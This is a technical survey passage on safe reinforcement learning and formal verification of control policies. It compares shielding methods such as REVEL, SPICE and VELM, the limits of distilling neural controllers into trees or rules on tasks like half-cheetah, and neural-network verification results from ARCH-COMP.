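A safety requirement matters most when training on a real system, where even half-trained policies must not crash. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) adapts PROPEL to this setting. Its algorithm, REVEL, combines a network f with a verified shield g and the shield's inductive invariant φ. As in Zhu and colleagues' method, the shield takes over whenever the network's action could lead out of φ. REVEL checks this with a worst-case model that covers every next state the real system could enter. A fixed shield can limit a good network because it covers only the states its original program could handle, so REVEL replaces the shield as the network learns.

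Training starts with a handwritten shield and a proof that it is safe. Each round has three steps:

1. Lift: train a network to imitate the current shield, and combine the two into one policy.
2. Update: improve the network by reinforcement learning, with the shield in place.
3. Project: find a new shield that imitates the combined policy, together with an invariant that proves the new shield safe.

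The first two steps do not change g or φ, so the current shield's proof still applies, and the third step returns only a shield with its own proof. Every policy used during training is therefore safe, as long as the model is correct.

As with a fixed shield, this method never requires verifying the network. That was essential in 2020, when the best available tools couldn't verify any network from REVEL's benchmarks within half an hour.

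### Finding a better shield

REVEL's shields are piecewise linear, much like oblique trees with linear leaves. The projection step improves a shield by picking a region, cutting it in two with a randomly sampled plane, and fitting a new safe formula on each side. It keeps the result if the shield is now closer to the combined policy, then tries another cut.

REVEL fits a formula by adjusting its weights step by step to bring its output closer to the network's actions, while keeping the formula provably safe. Before each step, REVEL draws a box around the current weights, larger than the step it is about to take. It searches the box for unsafe controllers and trims the box to exclude them, until it can prove that every remaining controller is safe. The proof uses abstract interpretation, which here passes a box of states through the controller and the model. REVEL then takes the step and,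 if the new weights fall outside the verified box of weights, moves them back to its edge.

The one-variable system s′ = 1.1s + a from the discussion of disturbances is an example. With the controller a = −ks, the next state is (1.1 − k)s, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there for any k from 0.1 to 2.1. Suppose k is 0.6 and the verifier has proved the interval from 0.4 to 0.8 safe. If a step moves k to 0.9, projection brings it back to 0.8, and the next interval might run from 0.6 to 1.0. If the network behaves like k = 2.5, which is unsafe, the shield's k can rise to 2.1 at most.

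REVEL never needs to know the whole set of safe controllers. It verifies only a narrow strip around the path that the weights take.

Anderson and colleagues extend PROPEL's regret bound with a term proportional to ζ, the share of steps on which the shield takes over. The network learns nothing from those steps, so frequent interventions slow its learning. Their proof drops a covariance term, and keeping it gives √ζ instead of ζ. If the shield intervenes on 1% of steps, √ζ is 0.1, so even rare interventions could matter more than the published bound suggests. The bound also applies to the performance of the shields, while REVEL deploys the combined policy.

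### Ten benchmarks

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with DDPG, whose reward penalised violations, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm that limits the expected number of violations. The table shows how often these two broke the safety property in an average training run, and how much of REVEL's training time went into finding shields:

| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | REVEL's time spent on shields |
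|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 73.7% |
| Road with a speed limit | 0 | 0 | 90.8% |
| The same in two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 95.1% |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93.0% |
| Noisy road in two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 96.5% |
| Obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 86.5% |
| Obstacle on the route | 96 | 118.6 | 83.2% |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8.0% |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 4.9% |
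| Loop around an obstacle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 78.5% |

Each baseline violated the property in eight of the ten tasks, though not the same eight. REVEL's proofs rule out such violations within the limits of its models. Ensuring safety reduced performance only slightly. REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven tasks, and on four it did better than a version of itself that kept the original shield. When there was an obstacle on the route, the fixed shield made the robot turn sharply, whereas REVEL's path was smooth. In cruise control, the fixed shield made the car brake earlier than necessary.

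The method required a lot of computation. On the noisy road in two dimensions, training the network took 16 minutes and finding shields took seven hours, even though each run built only five new shields. The pendulum and cruise control took little time because their safety properties are simple.

The guarantee also depends on a worst-case model of each task, which the researchers built by hand, using straight lines above and below curves such as sines to make verification feasible. The proofs in the experiments are weaker than the guarantee from the inductive argument, because they cover only a fixed number of steps from any state in φ. Someone also has to supply the first shield and its proof.

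### Learning the model during training

A handwritten model is often the hardest of these to provide. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents SPICE, which instead learns a model from the data it collects during training. At each step, SPICE calculates which actions are safe and applies the one closest to the network's proposal, so it projects single actions instead of whole policies and needs no distilled program.

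The calculation works backwards from the safety limit. Suppose a car's velocity is 0.9 and must not exceed 1. Each step adds 0.1 times the acceleration, plus an unknown error of up to 0.01. For the velocity to stay within the limit for two steps in the worst case, the accelerations a₀ and a₁ must satisfy

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

These conditions simplify to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. If the network proposes a₀ = 1 and the car can't brake, the closest safe choice is 0.8. If the car can brake at the next step, 0.9 is safe too. Conditions like these are called weakest preconditions because they exclude no more actions than the model requires. With linear conditions, finding the closest safe action is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

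Using a learned model makes the safety guarantee probabilistic. If the model's error bounds fail with probability δ at each step, the system stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. Guaranteeing 100 safe steps with 99% probability therefore requires a δ of at most about one in 10,000.

On REVEL's ten benchmarks, SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO on average, and only six on the mountain car, where CPO had 2,374. But it had 1,861 on the benchmark with an obstacle on the route and 1,211 on the pendulum. Anderson and colleagues attribute these weaker results to SPICE's short lookahead and to its linear approximation of the learned model, which is accurate only near the current state. The first policy also runs without protection because SPICE hasn't learned a model yet.

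Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, look ahead over the whole task. Their method, VELM, searches for formulas built from arithmetic, sines and cosines that fit the recorded motion. On cart-pole, it recovers the rule that the position grows by 0.02 times the velocity. According to its formulas, a push of size 10 changes the cart's velocity by 0.19 and the pole's angular velocity by −0.29, almost exactly what the usual constants give. VELM widens each prediction by the largest error seen in the data, and it learns a new model whenever the system leaves the predicted range.

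VELM returns to distillation to build its shield. It fits a separate linear formula to the network for each time step, and the tool Flow* encloses the states that these formulas can reach under the learned model. VELM then measures how far the enclosure extends past the safety limit, because a plain "unsafe" verdict can't guide training. It adds this distance to the imitation error as a penalty and raises the penalty's weight until the violation disappears.

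During exploration, the network may act at step t if its action is certain to lead into one of the verified sets for steps 0 to t + 1. Otherwise, the action comes from the linear formula for the latest set that contains the current state. The safety proof works only if that set's step is no later than t, because the verified steps could otherwise run out before the episode ends. The published algorithm doesn't include this restriction.

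Across ten tasks, six of them from the REVEL and SPICE experiments, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. It also replaced fewer of the neural network's actions, for example 12% on cart-pole compared with SPICE's 81%. Its returns were good except on a molecular network with seven variables, where it had to replace 49% of the actions.

VELM spent about 28% of its time on shields. When the obstacle was beside the route, this took 33 seconds, compared with 27,818 seconds for REVEL. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and training algorithms, but verification no longer took up most of the training time. VELM still doesn't protect the first policy, and its guarantee is probabilistic, like that of SPICE. Of these methods, only REVEL offers a worst-case guarantee from the first step of training, and it needs the handwritten model and shield to do so.

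### Verifying the trained policy itself

Faster verifiers have weakened the original reason for projecting onto programs. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) verify the network itself during training with α,β-CROWN. The verifier's bounds on the reachable states are differentiable, so training can directly push them away from the unsafe region.

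The method starts training with a short horizon and gradually lengthens it. It keeps a list of states that violate safety, or come close to doing so, at any stage, because a network that learns to be safe at step 50 can again become unsafe at step 10. If no single network is safe from every start state, the method saves one that works for some of them and trains another for the rest. Across five driving and drone tasks, the resulting controllers were proved safe over horizons up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods.

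These proofs cover only the first K steps and assume that a known ReLU network describes the system's motion. Wu and colleagues also aim for safety in the finished controller rather than during training, so the method suits training in simulation better than exploration on a real machine. The same is true of VESPA, which König and colleagues introduced in November 2026. VESPA also alternates between training and proof, but the tree itself keeps learning from its failed proofs, so there is no network to imitate and no projection.

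## Where distillation breaks down on complex tasks

Most proofs about trees and programs concern systems with two to four state variables, such as cart-pole. A simulated running robot has 17, and a camera image has thousands of pixels. Distillation can still produce controllers that perform well on some of these larger tasks, but almost nobody has proved anything about those controllers.

### Why trees grow so quickly

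Suppose a teacher's action is the sum of its d inputs, each between −1 and 1, and an axis-aligned tree with a constant action in each leaf must stay within δ of that action everywhere. This example is realistic because many good controllers, including the one-line pendulum program of Zhu and colleagues, are weighted sums of the state variables.

Each leaf covers a box. Within the box, the teacher's action varies by the total length of the box's sides, one per input. The best constant lies in the middle of that range, so its largest error is half the total, and the sides can add up to at most 2δ. A box with a given total has the largest volume when all its sides are equal, so no leaf can cover a volume of more than (2δ/d)ᵈ. The whole cube has a volume of 2ᵈ, so the tree needs at least

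2ᵈ ÷ (2δ/d)ᵈ = (d/δ)ᵈ

leaves. With δ = 0.1, this is 400 leaves for two inputs and 2.56 million for four. A regular grid reaches the bound exactly, so a cleverer choice of thresholds can't improve on it. If leaves can hold linear formulas, one leaf is enough.

Part of this growth occurs because the sum's range widens as inputs are added, while the tolerance stays the same. Using the average of the inputs removes that effect and lowers the bound to (1/δ)ᵈ, which is still 10,000 leaves for four inputs and 10¹⁷ for 17.

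### Matching only the states a robot visits

VIPER's tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 inputs and six continuous actions, seems to be a counterexample. Bastani and colleagues kept 96% of the network's return (4,014 against 4,189) with a tree of 9,757 nodes, of which 4,879 are leaves. A tree that split on each input just once along every path would need 131,072 leaves.

The tree can be this small because it only has to imitate the network in the states that occur during running, which are a tiny part of the state space. It has little or no data for other states. That is good enough for a high return, but to extend a proof about the tree to the network by treating the difference between their actions as a disturbance, the two must match closely throughout a region of the state space. Bastani and colleagues did not prove any properties of this tree.

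Better teacher networks seem harder to copy into trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* distils a half-cheetah network with a return of 8,898 into a tree of at most 1,024 leaves, which earns 5,023. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the tree earns 1,815 and its teacher 3,917. Swimmer, which has eight inputs and two actions, is the only one of the paper's three simulated robots whose tree matches its teacher, at 355. The paper suggests that the limit on leaves caused the losses. However, leaf counts can overstate what a task needs. On a lunar lander with continuous thrust, pruning the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered its average return only from 237 to 206.

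*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) avoids the loss by keeping the network. It analyses a half-cheetah network with a return of 9,668 to look for phases in the robot's movement and the reasons for its actions in each phase. The network's return is unchanged, but someone would still have to verify the network itself.

### Alternatives to a larger tree

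A more expressive student can be much smaller. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, combine slanted tests with a linear formula in each leaf. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network, group the visited states into clusters, and sample new states close to the cluster centres. Label these with the network's actions.
2. At each node, try many random slanted cuts and improve the best one with an evolutionary search. A cut is good if linear formulas fit the actions well on both sides.
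3. Remove terms from the formulas if they make little difference.
4. Merge neighbouring leaves if a single formula can serve both.
5. Run the resulting rules, add states where they differ clearly from the network, and repeat.

On the continuous mountain car task, two rules perform as well as the network. On half-cheetah, the rules keep about 75% of the network's return, compared with about 47% for an axis-aligned tree with constant leaves. The researchers tried deeper trees until the test error stopped improving, so more leaves alone would probably not have closed the gap.

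Most of the gain on half-cheetah may come from the linear formulas. Cubist, an older rule-learning program, also uses linear formulas but tests only one variable at a time. It did about as well as ORCAID on half-cheetah, though with a larger model.

With discrete actions, the leaves need no formulas, and slanted tests can make the tree much smaller. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) train trees with slanted tests without a teacher. They write the tree as a ReLU network that gives the same output for every input, which reverses the exact conversion of a network into a tree. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the tree, without the approximate gradients that SYMPOL needs. Their tree for lunar lander has 32 leaves, while VIPER's has more than 1,300.

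Slanted tests help less when there are several continuous actions and the leaves are constant. If the only action is the sum of four inputs, parallel slanted tests reduce the number of leaves from 2.56 million to 40. But if each of six actions follows a different input, a tree needs at least a million constant leaves at δ = 0.1, whatever their shape.

The student can also be a group of small networks. In *MAGNets*, Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024) add a narrow layer just before the teacher's output and train the teacher as usual. They then train a separate small ReLU network to predict the value of each unit in that layer, and combine the predictions using the teacher's own output weights. On half-cheetah, four networks of eight units each scored 4,570, compared with the teacher's 4,807.

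In another half-cheetah experiment, the narrow layer had only two units, and the students scored 4,420 compared with the teacher's 4,877. Two numbers computed from the state were therefore nearly enough to choose all six actions. This helps explain why imitating ordinary running is so much easier than the leaf bound suggests.

The table compares the students on half-cheetah. The teachers differ, so the shares are only a rough guide:

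| Student | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|
| VIPER tree, 4,879 leaves | 96% of 4,189 |
| Axis-aligned tree, at most 1,024 leaves | 56% of 8,898 |
| Axis-aligned tree in the ORCAID comparison | about 47% |
| ORCAID rules | about 75% |
| MAGNets, 32 units in total | 95% of 4,807 |

Dey and colleagues also distilled a network that controls a humanoid robot using 376 inputs. The students scored 862 and the teacher 803, but both scores are low because the task gives five points for each step the robot stays up, for up to 1,000 steps.

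### What the alternatives cost a verifier

As in any oblique tree, slanted tests split boxes into regions that are not all boxes. Merging leaves, as ORCAID does, creates regions that may be non-convex or disconnected, and the verifier has to handle each part separately.

Linear leaves cause a different problem, because the action now depends on the exact state. In the earlier system s′ = 1.1s + a, with the controller a = −0.6s and s between −1 and 1, the next state is 0.5s, so it is at most 0.5 from zero. A verifier that computes the range of a separately gets −0.6 to 0.6, and adding this to the range of 1.1s gives an upper bound of 1.7 for the next state. To avoid this overestimate, the verifier has to substitute the controller's formula into the dynamics. This is exact and easy with linear dynamics, but non-linear dynamics can produce products of state variables that the verifier has to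 approximate.

Linear leaves are worth the extra work for some properties. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* uses a tree with constant leaves, which can't hold the pole exactly upright as the network does, so the paper measures how far the pole strays and how often the force changes sign. Bastani and colleagues had to use linear leaves to prove that a pole comes to rest.

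With small networks, a verifier must again consider whether each unit is on or off at every step. Dey and colleagues avoid this by not verifying the closed loop. They divide the state space into boxes and use Sherlock, a network verifier, to bound each small network's output on each box. From these bounds they work out which actions the controller might take there. Mountain car took 252 boxes, some of which still allowed more than one action and would need further splitting. With 16 slices per variable, half-cheetah would need about 3 × 10²⁰ boxes. Even a complete set of such results would not show where the robot goes, because they cover only the controller's actions.

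Half-cheetah also may not have needed smaller networks for verification, since the teacher had 128 hidden units and Dey and colleagues themselves put the verifiers' practical limit at 300 to 400.

### Images

A threshold on one pixel means very little, so a tree for an image-based task first needs a short list of meaningful numbers. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted the positions and motion of the ball and paddle from the images. Their robustness check covers small changes to these numbers, but not image changes that cause extraction errors. Features can also be a bottleneck in tasks that don't use a camera. For example, Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 features by hand for their drones.

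*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) presents a pipeline that also learns to extract objects. A neural network finds the objects in each frame, and simpler algorithms classify them and track them between frames. Fixed formulas then compute quantities such as speeds and distances. Another network learns to play from these quantities, and the pipeline distils it into if-then rules that vote on the action.

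They compared this pipeline with a version that reads the true object positions from the game. The table shows the average scores for the best configuration on each game:

| Controller | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Network, true objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Network, extracted objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, extracted objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Boxing, distillation lowers the score by less than two points when the objects are correct and by 13 points when they are extracted, so errors in object extraction and distillation can compound. The Pong result is also fragile. It comes from the best of four configurations, each tested in only five episodes, and the rules from the other three lost on average when they used extracted objects.

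Grandien and colleagues verify neither the object extractor nor the rules, and proving the rules correct would still leave the extractor unverified. A proof could treat an error of a few pixels in the ball's position as a bounded disturbance. Missing an object entirely is more serious, because the pipeline fills in zeros and the rules act on them. In Pong, the extractor had the most trouble finding the ball. In a third game, Skiing, it often labelled the trees on the slope as the player.

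### Memory

A tree that reads only the current observation can't copy a network whose actions depend on earlier ones. Suppose a robot passes a sign that shows whether to turn left or right at a later junction, and the junction always looks the same. If each direction is correct half the time, a tree without memory will get half the turns wrong on average, however large it is.

The usual remedy is to add recent history to the input. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree takes the paddle's velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) as inputs. Calculating jerk from positions requires four successive readings. Verma and colleagues' racing programs similarly combine the last five readings of a sensor.

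Giving the tree recent readings as inputs works only if everything relevant happened recently, and it makes the tree even larger. The average of the last five readings from two sensors has ten inputs, so matching it within 0.1 for every combination of readings takes at least ten billion leaves that each output a constant. Many combinations can't occur if the readings change slowly, but the verifier still has to treat all ten numbers as part of the state.

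A recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, is harder still. A tree could take that memory as an input, but the network would have to keep running to update it, and the proof would have to cover those updates. There is little experimental evidence on distilling such policies for verification. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, for example, leave policies with memory out of their study.

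### Several agents

Small trees can imitate one member of a team fairly well. In all three games that Milani and colleagues tested, replacing one agent's network with a MAVIPER tree of depth 6 preserved more than 75% of the networks' performance. Replacing a whole team is harder because the trees also have to coordinate.

Verification also becomes harder, since each agent adds state variables and decisions. A tree of depth 6 has up to 64 leaves, so three agents with one such tree each have up to 262,144 combinations of leaves at every step, and an episode in these games lasts up to 25 steps. Milani and colleagues didn't verify their trees. Farooq and Iqbal did, but their collision check covers only two drones at a time and relies on estimates of how the other drones behave.

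### Contact and missing models

Walking robots repeatedly hit the ground, and each impact changes their velocity almost instantly. This makes verification difficult because a verifier tracks a set of possible states, and the impact doesn't happen at the same moment for all of them.

For example, suppose someone drops a ball from a height between 1 and 1.1 metres, and it bounces without losing speed. After 0.46 seconds, a ball from 1 metre is already moving up at 4.3 metres per second, while one from 1.1 metres is still falling at 4.5. The smallest box around all the possible states also includes a ball at rest just above the ground, which can't occur at that moment. The verifier can avoid this by tracking the rising and falling balls separately, but a robot with several feet can have many combinations of contacts, and they change at every stride. A simpler controller doesn't help, because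 the separate cases come from the physics.

Bastani and colleagues could handle bounces in their proof for simplified Pong because the ball moves in straight lines and bounces perfectly. They had no comparable proof for half-cheetah. In the locomotion results, the only robot whose tree matched its teacher was Swimmer, which moves through fluid without touching the ground. This fits the idea that contact also makes imitation harder, but Swimmer has fewer inputs and actions too, so contact may not be the reason.

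A policy can be distilled with only a runnable simulator, but proving how the controlled system behaves requires equations or guaranteed bounds on the next state. MuJoCo, the simulator behind half-cheetah, calculates contact forces by solving an optimisation problem at every step, so its next state is much harder to bound than that of cart-pole. Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong, so they could check only the robustness of their tree.

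### Verifying the network directly

Distillation also has to compete with better network verifiers. ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification tools, has a category for physical systems controlled by neural networks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 problems. The networks have at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and none has a memory. The table shows some of the harder problems and the results of three of the tools:

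| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaches a set height and stays there | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Double pendulum stays within limits | 4 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Cart-pole comes to rest in the centre | 4 | 227 s, smaller start region | no proof | no result |
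| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | 4 | no proof | no result | no proof |

On the obstacle problem, changing how a network is trained can help as much as replacing it. In robust training, the network learns from whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the resulting network about 180 times as fast as the ordinary one.

A simple controller is not always easier to verify. On cart-pole, the longer proof is for a neural network, even though trees were supposed to make this system easier. CORA's proof for the network covers ten seconds, or 500 control steps, and requires the cart and pole to be almost perfectly still for the last two seconds. VESPA's repaired trees averaged about 93 proven steps before the verifier failed or ran out of memory. The comparison is rough, since CORA used a different model and a start region with about a tenth of the volume. But a network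 that varies the force smoothly can draw nearby states together, while a tree that alternates between two fixed pushes keeps splitting the set of reachable states.

The tools have improved little in the past year. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools on the same 12 problems. The four tools that returned in 2026 reached essentially the same verdicts and improved mainly in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Because the organisers kept the same problems, these results can't show whether the tools could now handle larger ones.

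Both reports also show how much a verdict can depend on the model of the system. The fourth tool in 2026, immrax, assumes that the network adjusts its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It found that a single-pendulum controller violates a property that the other three tools proved.

None of the 12 problems involves contact or camera images. Direct verification avoids the question of how far the student differs from the teacher, but it hasn't been applied to walking robots either.

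### Where distillation still has an advantage

Trying to verify the network before distilling it now makes sense for a smooth system with up to about a dozen state variables, controlled by a feedforward network of a few hundred units. If verification succeeds, the proof covers the deployed controller, which loses no performance to imitation.

Distillation has a clearer advantage when the controller makes discrete choices in a system with whole-number variables. On planning problems such as stacking blocks, Jain and colleagues proved several tree ensembles safe, while the same method timed out on the neural networks they were distilled from. The advantage holds only if the trees are used in place of the networks, because one of the safe ensembles was distilled from an unsafe network.

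Another advantage is that safety proofs can cover unlimited time. The competition problems cover at most 40 seconds, whereas Zhu and colleagues found inductive invariants, which hold indefinitely, for programs controlling systems with up to 18 variables. A filter accounts for 16 of those 18.

Small students can also run on cheaper hardware. Dey and colleagues' original networks for lunar lander and mountain car didn't fit in the memory of an Arduino Uno, a basic microcontroller board. The distilled versions fit, and took about three milliseconds per decision for lunar lander and one for mountain car.

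A program used as a shield avoids the size problem because it doesn't have to match the network. But a shield for a walking robot still requires a model of contact and an invariant that holds through every step, and none of these methods has yet provided them.
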